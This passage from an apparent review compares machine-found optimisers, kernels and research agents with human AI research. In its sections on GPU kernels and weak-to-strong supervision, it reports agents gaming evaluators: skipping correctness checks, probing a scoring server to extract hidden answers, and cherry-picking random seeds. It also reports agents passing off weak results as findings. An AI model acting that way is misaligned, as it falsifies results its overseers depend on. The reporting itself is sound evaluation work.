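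Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, searched for a new optimiser. Each candidate was a program of any length built from 45 mathematical functions. The search used the same kind of evolution as AmoebaNet and started with 1,000 copies of AdamW. At each step it drew two programs, copied the better one and added, removed or changed a line in the copy. It then scored the new optimiser by using it to train a small model for up to 20 minutes.

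Most altered programs did the same thing as an earlier one. Software detected these duplicates without running them, so only about a tenth of the 200,000 to 300,000 programs in each run needed training. The whole search took about 3,000 TPU-days.

Good designs are much rarer in this space than in the NASNet or DARTS spaces. Random sampling of two million programs found nothing close to AdamW. Evolution also beat both random search and automatic tuning of AdamW's constants, even though each had four times as much compute. The search that found Lion therefore beat simpler searches more clearly than most architecture searches did, at least on the small training tasks.

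Good results on those tasks might not carry over to the real ones, which could be more than 10,000 times larger. In about half of 50 runs, performance on a larger task used as a check began to fall early while the search score kept rising. The researchers therefore tested promising programs on tasks 10 and then 100 times larger, dropping any that did worse than the baseline.

The winning program was cluttered. People removed an arcsine, a hyperbolic cosine and a clipping step, none of which it needed, and simplified the rest by hand. The result was Lion:

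$$c_t=\beta_1 m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)g_t,$$

$$w_t=w_{t-1}-\eta\,\big(\operatorname{sign}(c_t)+\lambda w_{t-1}\big),$$

$$m_t=\beta_2 m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)g_t.$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient, $m_t$ is its running average (the momentum), $w_t$ is the weight and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The $\lambda$ term, called weight decay, pulls weights towards zero. The defaults are $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\beta_2=0.99$. Only the sign of $c_t$ matters, so apart from weight decay every weight moves by $\eta$. For example, if the momentum is 0.02 and the new gradient is −0.1, then $c_t$ is 0.008 and the weight goes down by $\eta$. If the gradient is −0.3 instead, $c_t$ is −0.012 and the weight goes up by $\eta$.

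Lion stores one average per weight, while AdamW stores two. For one image model, this cut the number of TPU chips needed from 16 to 8. Human designers had already used the sign of the gradient in signSGD, an optimiser from 2018, but Lion updated the momentum differently.

The table shows some of Chen and colleagues' results. They used Adafactor, another human-designed optimiser, when memory was short. Augmentation means altering the training images to make them more varied.

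| Test | Model | Human-designed optimiser (%) | Lion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 76.3 (AdamW) | 76.5 |
| ImageNet | ViT-B/16 | 75.5 (AdamW) | 77.4 |
| ImageNet, strong augmentation | ViT-B/16 | 80.1 (AdamW) | 80.8 |
| ImageNet, without training on its labels | BASIC-L | 85.7 (Adafactor) | 88.3 |
| 21 language-understanding tasks | 7.5-billion-parameter language model | 61.3 (Adafactor) | 61.7 |

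The BASIC-L result was two points above the previous record. Lion trained language models up to twice as fast as AdamW on two small datasets. On a much larger dataset, it made no difference to perplexity, but the models did slightly better on the final tasks. Google used Lion in the system that predicts clicks on its search advertisements.

### Lion against well-tuned rivals

Other groups found less benefit from Lion. *No Train No Gain* (2023) reported that training sometimes broke down when Lion replaced AdamW without other changes. In *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget* (2025), Lion used the fewest GPU-hours of three optimisers, but the model trained with AdamW did best on the final tasks. The paper suggests that inventors get better results than outsiders because they know how to tune their own optimiser and have less practice with its rivals.

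Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tried to remove that advantage. They tuned eleven optimisers on language models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, adjusting one setting at a time until no change improved the result. The best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion and 0.1 for AdamW, so giving both the same value would have put one of them at a disadvantage. They measured speed by how much text a model needed to reach a given loss.

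After tuning, Lion and the other optimisers that treat each weight separately were on average less than 1.2 times as fast as AdamW. Muon and SOAP, two human designs that treat a layer's weights as a matrix, were about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW on the smaller models, but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe made training up to twice as fast, so a poorly tuned AdamW baseline had made the new methods look better than they were, as happened with the LSTM in 2019.

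Muon and SOAP have since done well on larger models. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) tested both at NVIDIA on models with several billion parameters, trained on trillions of tokens, and both consistently beat AdamW. Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K2 model with a version of Muon. For language models, optimisers designed by people now outperform Lion, which was found by machine search. Wen and colleagues didn't test image models, where Lion's gains were largest.

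### A learned rule for reinforcement learning

In October 2025, *Nature* published a Google DeepMind paper on an RL algorithm that a machine had discovered. People normally write the rule for updating an RL agent's weights from its experience. DeepMind's researchers replaced part of this rule with a neural network, which produces the targets that the agent learns to match. Many agents learned to play games using this network, and a program gradually adjusted it to increase the reward they earned.

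A version developed on 57 Atari games outscored leading human-designed algorithms on those games, including DeepMind's own MuZero. It also did well on games not used in its development. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues cite this work in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) as evidence that learned rules can transfer to new environments.

That transfer matters because earlier learned rules often failed at it. Chen and colleagues had searched for readable programs partly because neural-network optimisers trained on small tasks struggled on much larger ones. A neural network is also harder to simplify by hand than Lion was. DeepMind measured the main scores itself, and Lion's history is a reason not to treat the ranking as settled until outsiders have tuned the human-designed rules. Success at games is also weak evidence of how well the rule would work in the RL that developers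 use to train language models.

### AlphaEvolve in Google's data centres

AlphaEvolve, the system behind ArchAgent's cache policies and the 2026 search for activation functions, uses a language model to rewrite programs that scored well. An engineer marks the part of the code to improve and supplies the evaluator that scores each program.

If AlphaEvolve always built on the highest-scoring program, it would soon be refining a single idea. It avoids this with two methods, which *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) identifies as MAP-Elites and an island model. MAP-Elites sorts programs into cells by their characteristics and keeps the best in each cell, so an unusual program can survive with a mediocre score. The island model divides the population into groups that evolve mostly separately.

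Google DeepMind reported these gains in 2025:

| Target | Reported gain |
|---|---|
| Assigning jobs to machines in data centres | recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources on average |
| A matrix-multiplication kernel used to train Gemini | 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1% |
| An implementation of FlashAttention, a fast method of computing attention | up to 32.5% faster |

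The scheduling gain comes from a short formula for assigning new jobs to machines. It reduces the waste that occurs when a machine runs out of memory while its processors are idle, or the reverse. Google had been using the formula for over a year when it announced the result, so it passes the adoption test, and 0.7% of Google's computing resources is worth a great deal of money. But the workloads are private, so the percentages rest on Google's own measurements.

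As with OpenAI's circuits, speeding up one part speeds up the whole system by less. A kernel that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time. If that saved 1% of training time, the kernel had accounted for only about 5% of the total, which is the most that speeding up the kernel could have saved.

### Load balancing and other systems problems

Cheng, Liu and their co-authors at the University of California, Berkeley, tried three open-source systems of this type on ten problems from computer-systems research. Their best-known result concerns mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks, called experts. Experts that receive many tokens can overload the GPUs that hold them, so a balancing program copies these experts and spreads the load.

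The search began with DeepSeek's open-source balancer, which took 693 milliseconds to rearrange the experts. An unpublished program from a frontier AI company took 19.5 milliseconds. The best evolved program took 1.51 milliseconds, 13 times faster than the unpublished one, with the same quality of balance. Human engineers had already made a larger improvement, 36-fold, by going from 693 to 19.5 milliseconds.

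The evolved program replaces a slow loop with operations on whole arrays and assigns experts to GPUs in a zigzag order. For example, if eight experts have loads of 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, the program gives the first four to GPUs 1 to 4 in order and the next four in reverse order, so every GPU gets a load of 9.

The 13-fold figure is the best result, measured in a 168-line simulator. The paper and *Let the Barbarians In*, a SIGOPS summary by the same group, both also report a five-fold improvement for this task without explaining the difference. ShinkaEvolve, which the case study credits with the fastest program, averaged 0.118 and 0.120 on the task's combined score with two language models, below the human baseline of 0.127. GEPA, another of the three systems, reached 0.134 with one of the models.

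The researchers also helped the search by suggesting proportional allocation when the load-balancing score stopped improving. The language model then found an 18th-century method for sharing out seats in the US Congress, which raised the score by 28%. The reported running costs of at most $30 per problem exclude the hours or days that researchers spent on prompts and evaluators.

Results on the other problems varied:

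- On the use of cheap cloud machines that may disappear at short notice, the best program saved 6% more than the published human policy on average. The 35% in the paper's introduction comes from the most favourable cases.
- On moving data between cloud providers, the systems found no improvement.
- On ordering database transactions as they arrive, one system matched the best published method, probably because the language model had seen the paper in training.

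### Weaknesses outside the benchmark

In *AIChilles*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) checked whether such programs still perform well on unfamiliar work. They used three systems and two language models to evolve 30 new programs for five of these problems, including load balancing. An agent then searched for valid inputs on which an evolved program did worse than the human-written original.

It found 49 distinct weaknesses. The evolved program was much slower in 25, used far more memory in 11, failed outright in 7 and gave worse answers in 6. One human-written program for assigning language models to GPUs has 45 lines and makes a single pass through the models. An evolved replacement has 456 lines, tries many arrangements and repeatedly swaps models between GPUs. It scored higher on the benchmark, but its running time grew much faster with the number of GPUs, which could delay decisions in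 a busy data centre.

The test is one-sided, since Zhou and colleagues didn't search equally hard for inputs on which the human programs did worse. Some of the weaknesses may also be acceptable in exchange for better results on common inputs. But when they penalised weaknesses during the search, the final programs avoided the hidden failures, their benchmark gains shrank, and some programs fell back close to the human baseline. Part of the original gain had therefore come from giving up robustness that the evaluator didn't measure.

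### GPU kernels that cheat

Kernels seem ideal for automated search because a program can check their output against a known reference and measure their speed. AlphaEvolve has found faster kernels this way, but a poorly designed evaluator can give a useless kernel a high score.

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models to write kernels for NVIDIA GPUs. Sakana said its kernels often ran 10 to 100 times faster than the standard versions in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Because Sakana had published the kernels, outside programmers were soon able to rerun some of them. They found that one kernel with a claimed speed-up of about 150 times was roughly three times slower than the standard version. Sakana acknowledged that its system had exploited a flaw in the evaluator's handling of memory, which let some kernels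 avoid the correctness check, and said it would revise its claims.

Kernels can also pass every check and still be of little use. Srikanth and colleagues at the company Weco AI had research agents speed up individual kernels, then put the kernels into complete training programs to see how much of the speedup remained. Across 38 combinations of kernel and training program, a simple agent's kernels amounted to reward hacking, producing misleading gains, in 55% of cases. The rate was 39% for an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years and 32% for one that another AI agent had improved, a difference of only three cases.

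### Training code

An agent that edits training code can change the architecture, the optimiser and their settings at once. In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a small public version of this task called autoresearch. An agent edits the code that trains a small language model, runs it for five minutes on one GPU, keeps the change if the model predicts unseen text better, and tries again.

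Karpathy reported that his agent tried about 700 changes in two days and found about 20 that helped. Together, they cut the time to train a model to the level of GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or 11%, in code he had already tuned by hand. The result combines human and machine work, because Karpathy built the starting code and tested the agent's changes on a larger model himself. That test was important because the optimisers' gains shrank so much as model size increased.

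Yang (2026), in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, says the advantage of automated search is that AI can search more configurations of a learning algorithm than people can explore by hand. Random search has that advantage too. Finding 20 useful changes among 700 is impressive if most sensible changes to well-tuned code fail, but it is hard to tell how much the agent's judgement contributed without a simple search over the same code to compare against.

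Anthropic reports much larger gains on a private test. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), it says its models went from making a piece of training code run about 3 times as fast to about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast.

This is strong evidence that the newest model does better than a person with one working day. It doesn't show that the model beats the best a person could do, because the fourfold speed-up used for comparison is not a human limit. Anthropic's figure covers only one time limit, whereas METR, a research organisation, has compared agents and people at several. The speed-up also depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and more efficient code would leave room for a much smaller one. Anthropic set the task and measured its own models, so its figures are self-reported, like Google's for AlphaEvolve.

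### Agents that rewrite agents

Srikanth and colleagues had an agent improve the code of another research agent. This code controls how a language model searches for solutions, what it keeps in memory and how it checks its work. The model stayed the same. Each new version worked on a set of AI research tasks within a fixed budget, and the program kept only versions that scored better on data hidden from them.

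In eight days, the agent proposed 99 rewrites and the program kept seven. The score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for the agent Weco's engineers had built. On four outside benchmarks, the final version matched or beat the human-built agent. One change replaced the full history in each prompt with a short summary, which made prompts up to 50 times shorter and left more of the budget for new attempts.

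This is one of the better comparisons with human work, because engineers had spent two years improving the baseline product and the tests include tasks that were not used in the search. But Weco ran the comparison itself, and the human-built agent proposed the rewrites, using a stronger language model than the agents it was improving used. One repeat run produced only two accepted rewrites, and another produced only four.

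The researchers also had an improved agent, taken from midway through the run, propose further rewrites. If better agents were also better at improving agents, progress should have sped up. Across three runs each, the average score was 0.780 when the improved agent proposed the rewrites and 0.782 when the human-built one did. The runs varied too much to show which agent was better at proposing rewrites.

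## Agents and humans compared on whole research problems

Few of the cases described so far gave people and machines the same resources, and each concerns one part of an AI system or of the process that builds it. Since 2024, several groups have given research agents larger problems, which would take an AI researcher from a day to several months, and compared the results with human work. Agents do well on these problems when a program can score every attempt, but badly when they have to judge for themselves whether an answer is good enough.

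### Equal hours on engineering problems

The most evenly matched comparison is *RE-Bench*, which Wijk, Lin and colleagues at METR ran in 2024. They gave human experts and agents the same seven tasks, including speeding up a GPU kernel, fine-tuning GPT-2 to answer questions and running an experiment on scaling laws. Each participant received a starting solution to improve, a machine with one to six GPUs and a way to score their progress. The 61 human experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each, and about a quarter of those attempts matched or beat a strong solution that the researchers had prepared.

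The agents ran on o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours, they scored twice as high as the best agent.

The 32 hours are a total across several attempts. For people, that means the best result from four experts who each worked for eight hours, not one expert working for 32. Agents could also split their time into short runs and keep the best. Most of their runs scored close to zero, but they submitted solutions more than ten times as fast as people and occasionally found a very good one. If a single run has probability $p$ of finding a good solution, then $k$ independent runs find at least one with probability

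$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If $p$, the chance that a half-hour run succeeds, is 10%, then at least one of the 16 runs that fit into eight hours will succeed about 81% of the time. This works only if something can identify the successful run, and all seven tasks came with a scoring program. On the kernel task, both models found solutions that beat those of all nine experts who tried it.

Wijk and colleagues warn that their tasks are smaller than real research engineering, with clearer goals and quicker feedback, which favours the agents. But running a model costs far less than hiring an expert, so a comparison at equal cost would have given the agents many more attempts.

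RE-Bench's published comparison covers only those two models, both from 2024, so its eight-hour crossover is out of date. On the training-code task in the previous section, Anthropic's newest model far exceeded what a skilled person achieves in four to eight hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks that take a skilled person "at least" 16 hours. Neither result is a RE-Bench score or shows who would win at 32 hours. But on engineering tasks with a clear score, experts very probably now need well over eight hours to overtake agents.

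### An open problem in alignment research

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including researchers at Anthropic, reported a much larger lead for agents in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, this time on an open research problem. The problem, weak-to-strong supervision, comes from alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Weak-to-strong supervision imitates this by training a larger model on a small model's labels, some of which are wrong. The researcher's job is to find a training method that lets the larger model outperform the small one.

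The score is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{s-w}{c-w}.$$

Here $w$ is the weak teacher's accuracy, $s$ is the strong model's accuracy after learning from the teacher, and $c$ is the accuracy the strong model would reach if trained on correct labels. Suppose the teacher gets 60% of answers right and the strong model could reach 80% with correct labels. A method that brings the strong model to 64.6% has a PGR of 0.23, and one that brings it to 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97.

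In the study's main task, models had to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, sharing findings and code through a forum, and reached 0.97. The agents' work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The gap is too large to be explained by luck, but the tasks differed somewhat. The people tuned existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents also worked for 800 hours in total, whereas two people working eight hours a day for seven days would work 112. The costs were closer. At the $150 an hour Anthropic paid researchers in a later study, 112 hours of human work would cost $16,800, before any computing.

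People also guided the search by assigning each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. Without these, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, although Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that they still reached almost three times the human score. More detailed guidance made the agents less effective. In early trials, agents that had to follow a fixed sequence of steps did worse than agents that planned their own work, because the sequence led them to run full experiments before they had tested an idea on a small scale.

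### Cheating, and whether the methods transferred

Reward hacking took several forms:

- On a maths version of the task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct. It ignored the teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer.
- On a coding version, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge and read off which ones worked.
- Some agents extracted the hidden answers from the scoring server. They changed their prediction for one test example, left the rest alone and resubmitted. If the score rose, the new prediction was right. They did this for the five examples they were least sure about.
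- One agent trained with many random seeds, kept the luckiest model, used it to train the next generation and repeated the process.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the agents were allowed around ten over hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the cheating entries.

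Unlimited submissions could inflate even honest scores through luck, so Wen and colleagues tested two of the methods on maths and coding data that the agents hadn't used to develop them. They allowed new settings but no other changes. The best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, the latter about twice the best human-tuned result, so its lead over the human baseline wasn't just a product of repeated scoring. The other method scored 0.75 on maths but made the model worse on coding.

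The researchers tried one method on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. It gained half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical report it had scored 0.78, so the method that scored 0.97 may never have been tested on a production model.

The way the method works suggests why it failed. It estimates how often the teacher is wrong on each kind of example, then combines the teacher's label with the strong model's own opinion by Bayes' rule:

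$$P(A\mid \text{label})\propto P(\text{label}\mid A)\,P(A).$$

Suppose the strong model gives reply A a 70% chance of being the better one, the teacher picks reply B, and the teacher is right 60% of the time on such examples. The combined probability for A is then

$$\frac{0.7\times0.4}{0.7\times0.4+0.3\times0.6}\approx 61\%,$$

so the method overrules the teacher. On Anthropic's production data, however, the strong model barely preferred one reply to the other. If its opinion is 50–50, the combined probability for A is 40%, exactly what the teacher's label implies by itself, and the method corrects nothing. Wen and colleagues suspect that a better way of asking the model for its opinion would help, since they tried only the simplest.

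Anthropic says the result is "certainly not a sign" that its models are general-purpose alignment scientists, because the researchers chose a problem with a single objective score.

### Twenty-eight researchers with one attempt each

A follow-up in August 2026 used more problems and a larger human group. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had agents look for training methods that make small open models less prone to ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) and giving in to jailbreaks. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, and each method had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

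Three to five benchmarks measured each kind of behaviour. The score was the geometric mean of the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed on each:

$$\left(\prod_{b=1}^{n}\frac{s_b-s_b^0}{1-s_b^0}\right)^{1/n},$$

where $s_b^0$ is the model's score on benchmark $b$ before training and $s_b$ its score afterwards. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third has an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero. This stops an agent from doing well by fixing one benchmark and ignoring the rest. A separate check rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

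The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. They also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and in nearly all of a series of simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. They transferred more broadly than the weak-to-strong methods had.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten problems, with up to eight hours per idea. They had 2.5 years of experience in the field on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after 6.4 hours of searching on average.

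Chen and colleagues say they "do not treat this as a direct comparison", because the human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. Scoring by geometric mean adds to this disadvantage, since a promising idea that fails on one benchmark scores zero, and only the agents could repair it. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities. The agents' score is also the best of roughly 150 noisy measurements.

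On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%. The 85% is the average for the best method from each of several runs, while the 20% is the average for all six human ideas. Anthropic says the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human idea. Much of the agents' lead seems to have come from repeated attempts, since on six of the seven problems they needed between 2.8 and 14.5 hours of trial and error to overtake the best human idea.

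But the agents didn't seem to need humans to suggest ideas. Chen and colleagues started each of 30 new runs from a human idea, and these did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. All the runs began with a review of the published literature, so the agents still had plenty of human ideas to draw on. On sycophancy, for example, 98% of the agents' methods followed one published technique.

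A monitoring program found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. None of the cheating attempts became a reported result.

The study's last experiment is closer to production work. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to create training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. The agent closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This time the agent searched on the production model, which may be why it succeeded where the weak-to-strong method had failed on Sonnet 4. However, the agent was optimising for the same automated audit that was used to measure the 65%, and the audit covers only the ten behaviours in the study.

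### Agents against published results

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's research agent of the same name scored better than the published state of the art on 6 of 20 varied machine-learning tasks.

Researchers studied the AI agent AIRA2 in more detail on 30 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive models. After 24 hours on eight GPUs, AIRA2's average percentile rank was 81.5%, equivalent to finishing 186th out of 1,001 entrants. This is a good result against many human competitors, though not against the winners. The language model AIRA2 uses may also have seen some of the competitions' published solutions in training.

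The researchers removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. The table shows average percentile ranks, which have standard errors of about three to four points.

| Version | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Full system with Gemini 3.1 | 81.5 | 83.1 |
| Full system with Gemini 3.0 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 3.0, independent attempts instead of evolution | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| Gemini 3.0, agents score their own work | 56.8 | 56.3 |
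| Gemini 3.0, one GPU instead of eight | 56.8 | 63.5 |

The version with independent attempts is a test of how well simple search does. It uses the same language model and eight GPUs but never builds on earlier solutions, and after 72 hours it was nearly 11 points behind the version that does. Learning from earlier attempts clearly helped here, more than it had in much of architecture search.

Reliable scoring helped even more. In the full system, a separate program scores each solution on data whose answers the agents can't see, and the final choice is based on another hidden portion. When agents scored their own work, lucky data splits and bugs in their scoring code misled the search, and another 48 hours brought no improvement.

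Most of these competitions reward a good model for one dataset, and the winning entry may contain no reusable idea. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built *MLS-Bench* to measure whether agents can invent methods that work more widely. In each of its 140 tasks, an agent can change one component, such as an optimiser or a loss function, while the rest of the system stays fixed. The new method must work in at least three settings. Most tasks can't run at full scale, so the researchers used smaller versions in which the human methods still rank in their published order.

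On each measure, the worst human method in the comparison scores 0 and the best scores 50. The best human method overall averages less than 50 because no single method is best on every measure. The table gives the agents' final scores.

| Area | Best human method | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 areas | 42.6 | 36.0 | 34.9 | 27.8 |
| Optimisation and theory | 41.3 | 50.1 | 42.9 | 45.4 |
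| Deep learning (architectures, losses) | 41.3 | 38.5 | 44.8 | 31.6 |
| Language models | 43.7 | 35.0 | 43.8 | 34.7 |
| Robotics | 41.7 | 45.6 | 31.9 | 21.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 35.2 | 28.2 | 26.9 | 12.4 |
| Time series | 42.8 | 29.8 | 34.7 | 19.5 |

Agents did worse than people overall but better in some areas, including optimisation and deep learning, which cover many of the subtasks in the earlier sections. Machines may be unusually well suited to optimisation and architecture design, and a reader who knew only those cases would overestimate how well agents do elsewhere.

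The benchmark is also a demanding test for the agents. Each could test its method only three times, whereas ASI-ARCH ran 1,773 experiments, and the human methods are the best from many years of published work. Newer models have also appeared since. Still, Lyu and colleagues found that extra attempts improved results quickly on easier tasks before the gains levelled off, and that on a harder deep-learning task the agent stayed below the best human method. When an evolutionary search had access to only two of the three settings, its scores on those two held steady or rose while its score on the hidden one fell.

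Agents were also poor at deciding which experiments to run. On five language-model tasks, Lyu and colleagues replaced two full-sized test runs with a computing budget that agents could divide among up to 20 smaller runs. Four of the five agents did worse with this budget than with the two full-sized runs. Experts who read the submissions found that agents mostly recombined parts of the human methods they had been shown and presented the result as new.

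### Questions without a score

In all these studies, people had already decided what to measure. Much of research is making that decision, choosing a hypothesis, working out what evidence would settle it and noticing when an approach has failed.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested this with what it calls shadow evaluations. It used the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question and write a publishable paper. It had $3,000 for the language model, extra credit for GPUs and full web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's work as if it were a conference submission.

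The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents understood the questions and proposed directions much like the ones the authors had taken. They then tested these ideas on small datasets they had made up or picked by hand, and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never changed course substantially afterwards.

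The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and none of the reviews recommended acceptance. The human authors later made many of the same complaints. The agents responded to the reviews by adding caveats to the text instead of redesigning the experiments. They spent less than half of their model budget and stopped with hours left, so a shortage of money or time doesn't explain the failure.

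Opus 4.8 is a newer version of the model that beat two researchers at weak-to-strong supervision, so a weaker model doesn't explain the result either. In the weak-to-strong study, an agent could try an idea, look at the score and try another. Here the agent had to judge the quality of its own work, and the reviews it received contained objections rather than a score it could try to raise.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. The original authors had spent months on their papers, and no human team had to produce one in six days, which most would find very hard. Kirgis and colleagues' result shows that the agents fell short of a professional standard, but it doesn't show that people would have done better in the same time. A repeat of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol, running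 in OpenAI's own Codex software, produced nearly all the same failures, so the choice of model and software probably didn't cause them.

AI-written papers have passed peer review. One of three papers from Sakana AI's AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a 2025 conference workshop. The company Intology reported that its system Zochi had a paper accepted at a leading language-research conference, with human help on the manuscript. Kirgis and colleagues consider this weak evidence, because agents can write papers cheaply and developers don't have to disclose rejected papers. Peer review is also unreliable. When NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if reviewed again.

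### The laboratories' own figures

Agents have improved fastest at work that supports research, such as reproducing a published paper's results. CORE-Bench tests this by giving a model the paper's code and data. According to Anthropic, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark 15 months later.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its own research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI. Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes the scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of work under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. By August, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, and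 more than 90% was at AL3 or above. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that none was at AL5, which would require Claude to find a problem, decide what to do about it, then build, test and deploy the solution.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese report on the index, describes the method in more detail. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI they used. A separate copy of Claude then assigned the automation level.

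Anthropic's models therefore rated their own contribution. A grader that is slightly too quick to count collaborating as leading could inflate the figure considerably, because most of the remaining work is already at AL3. The rise since February is probably better evidence than the figure itself, if Anthropic graded both months the same way. The company says it will let outside evaluators check its key figures.

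Even a perfectly accurate index would not show that Claude does the work better than people. A task counts towards the 26% if Claude can do most of it, whether the result is better than a researcher's, equally good, or worse but cheaper. The percentage also does not translate directly into faster progress, because the tasks people still do may be the ones that delay the rest.

OpenAI made a similar claim in *Research acceleration*, a post from early September 2026. It said that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and choose what to study. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

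The word "intern" seems about right for what the other studies found. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to step in during more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours. OpenAI said in July that GPT-5.6 Sol helped train a smaller model called Luna and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page system card OpenAI published for the model doesn't mention this, so outsiders can't tell how much of the work Sol did.

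## What the cases share and how far they generalise

The table sets the main cases against the four tests. A dash means there is no clear result.

| Case | Beats published human designs? | Beats people on an equal budget? | Beats a simple search? | In use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet, AmoebaNet | yes, by about a point on ImageNet | – | yes, by a little | little |
| DARTS | no | – | on one task of two | – |
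| ASI-ARCH | narrowly, from single runs | – | – | none known |
| Context-First DeltaNet | yes, narrowly | – | – | none known |
| AlphaChip | mixed | no, on public circuits | mostly no, on public circuits | yes, in Google's chips |
| PrefixRL's adders | yes | – | – | yes, in NVIDIA's GPUs |
| ArchAgent | yes, by under 1% on well-studied tests | – | – | none known |
| Swish | about level | – | – | yes, mostly inside SwiGLU |
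| Lion | at first, but newer human designs do better on language models | – | yes, clearly | some, at Google |
| AlphaEvolve in data centres | yes, by Google's figures | – | – | yes |
| Agents on RE-Bench, 2024 | – | yes at 2 hours, no at 8 or 32 | – | – |
| Agents on weak-to-strong supervision | yes, by a wide margin | yes at similar cost, with many more hours | – | no gain on a production model |

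Most of the cases pass the score test, but a search that failed it would seldom have become a well-known paper. The equal-budget column has only three entries, and in one of them people won with less computing power. The usual claim that AI outperforms human experts therefore rests mostly on comparisons with designs that people had finished earlier and with fewer resources.

The size of the gain doesn't predict whether a result is adopted. NVIDIA's adders and Google's scheduling formula came from searches that optimised almost exactly what the companies wanted to save, and Swish takes one line of code to implement. A new attention layer, by contrast, needs fast kernels and has to keep its advantage in a much larger model before anyone will risk an expensive training run on it. Adoption is also weak evidence that the search was good, since Google uses AlphaChip even though it did poorly against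 annealing.

### From parts to the whole

The argument that these successes will spread runs roughly as follows:

1. Where a program can score every attempt, machines match or beat people.
2. The designs that machines can propose have widened from fixed menus to any program.
3. Programs can score more and more of the work that goes into AI research.
4. So machines will match or beat people at more and more of AI research.

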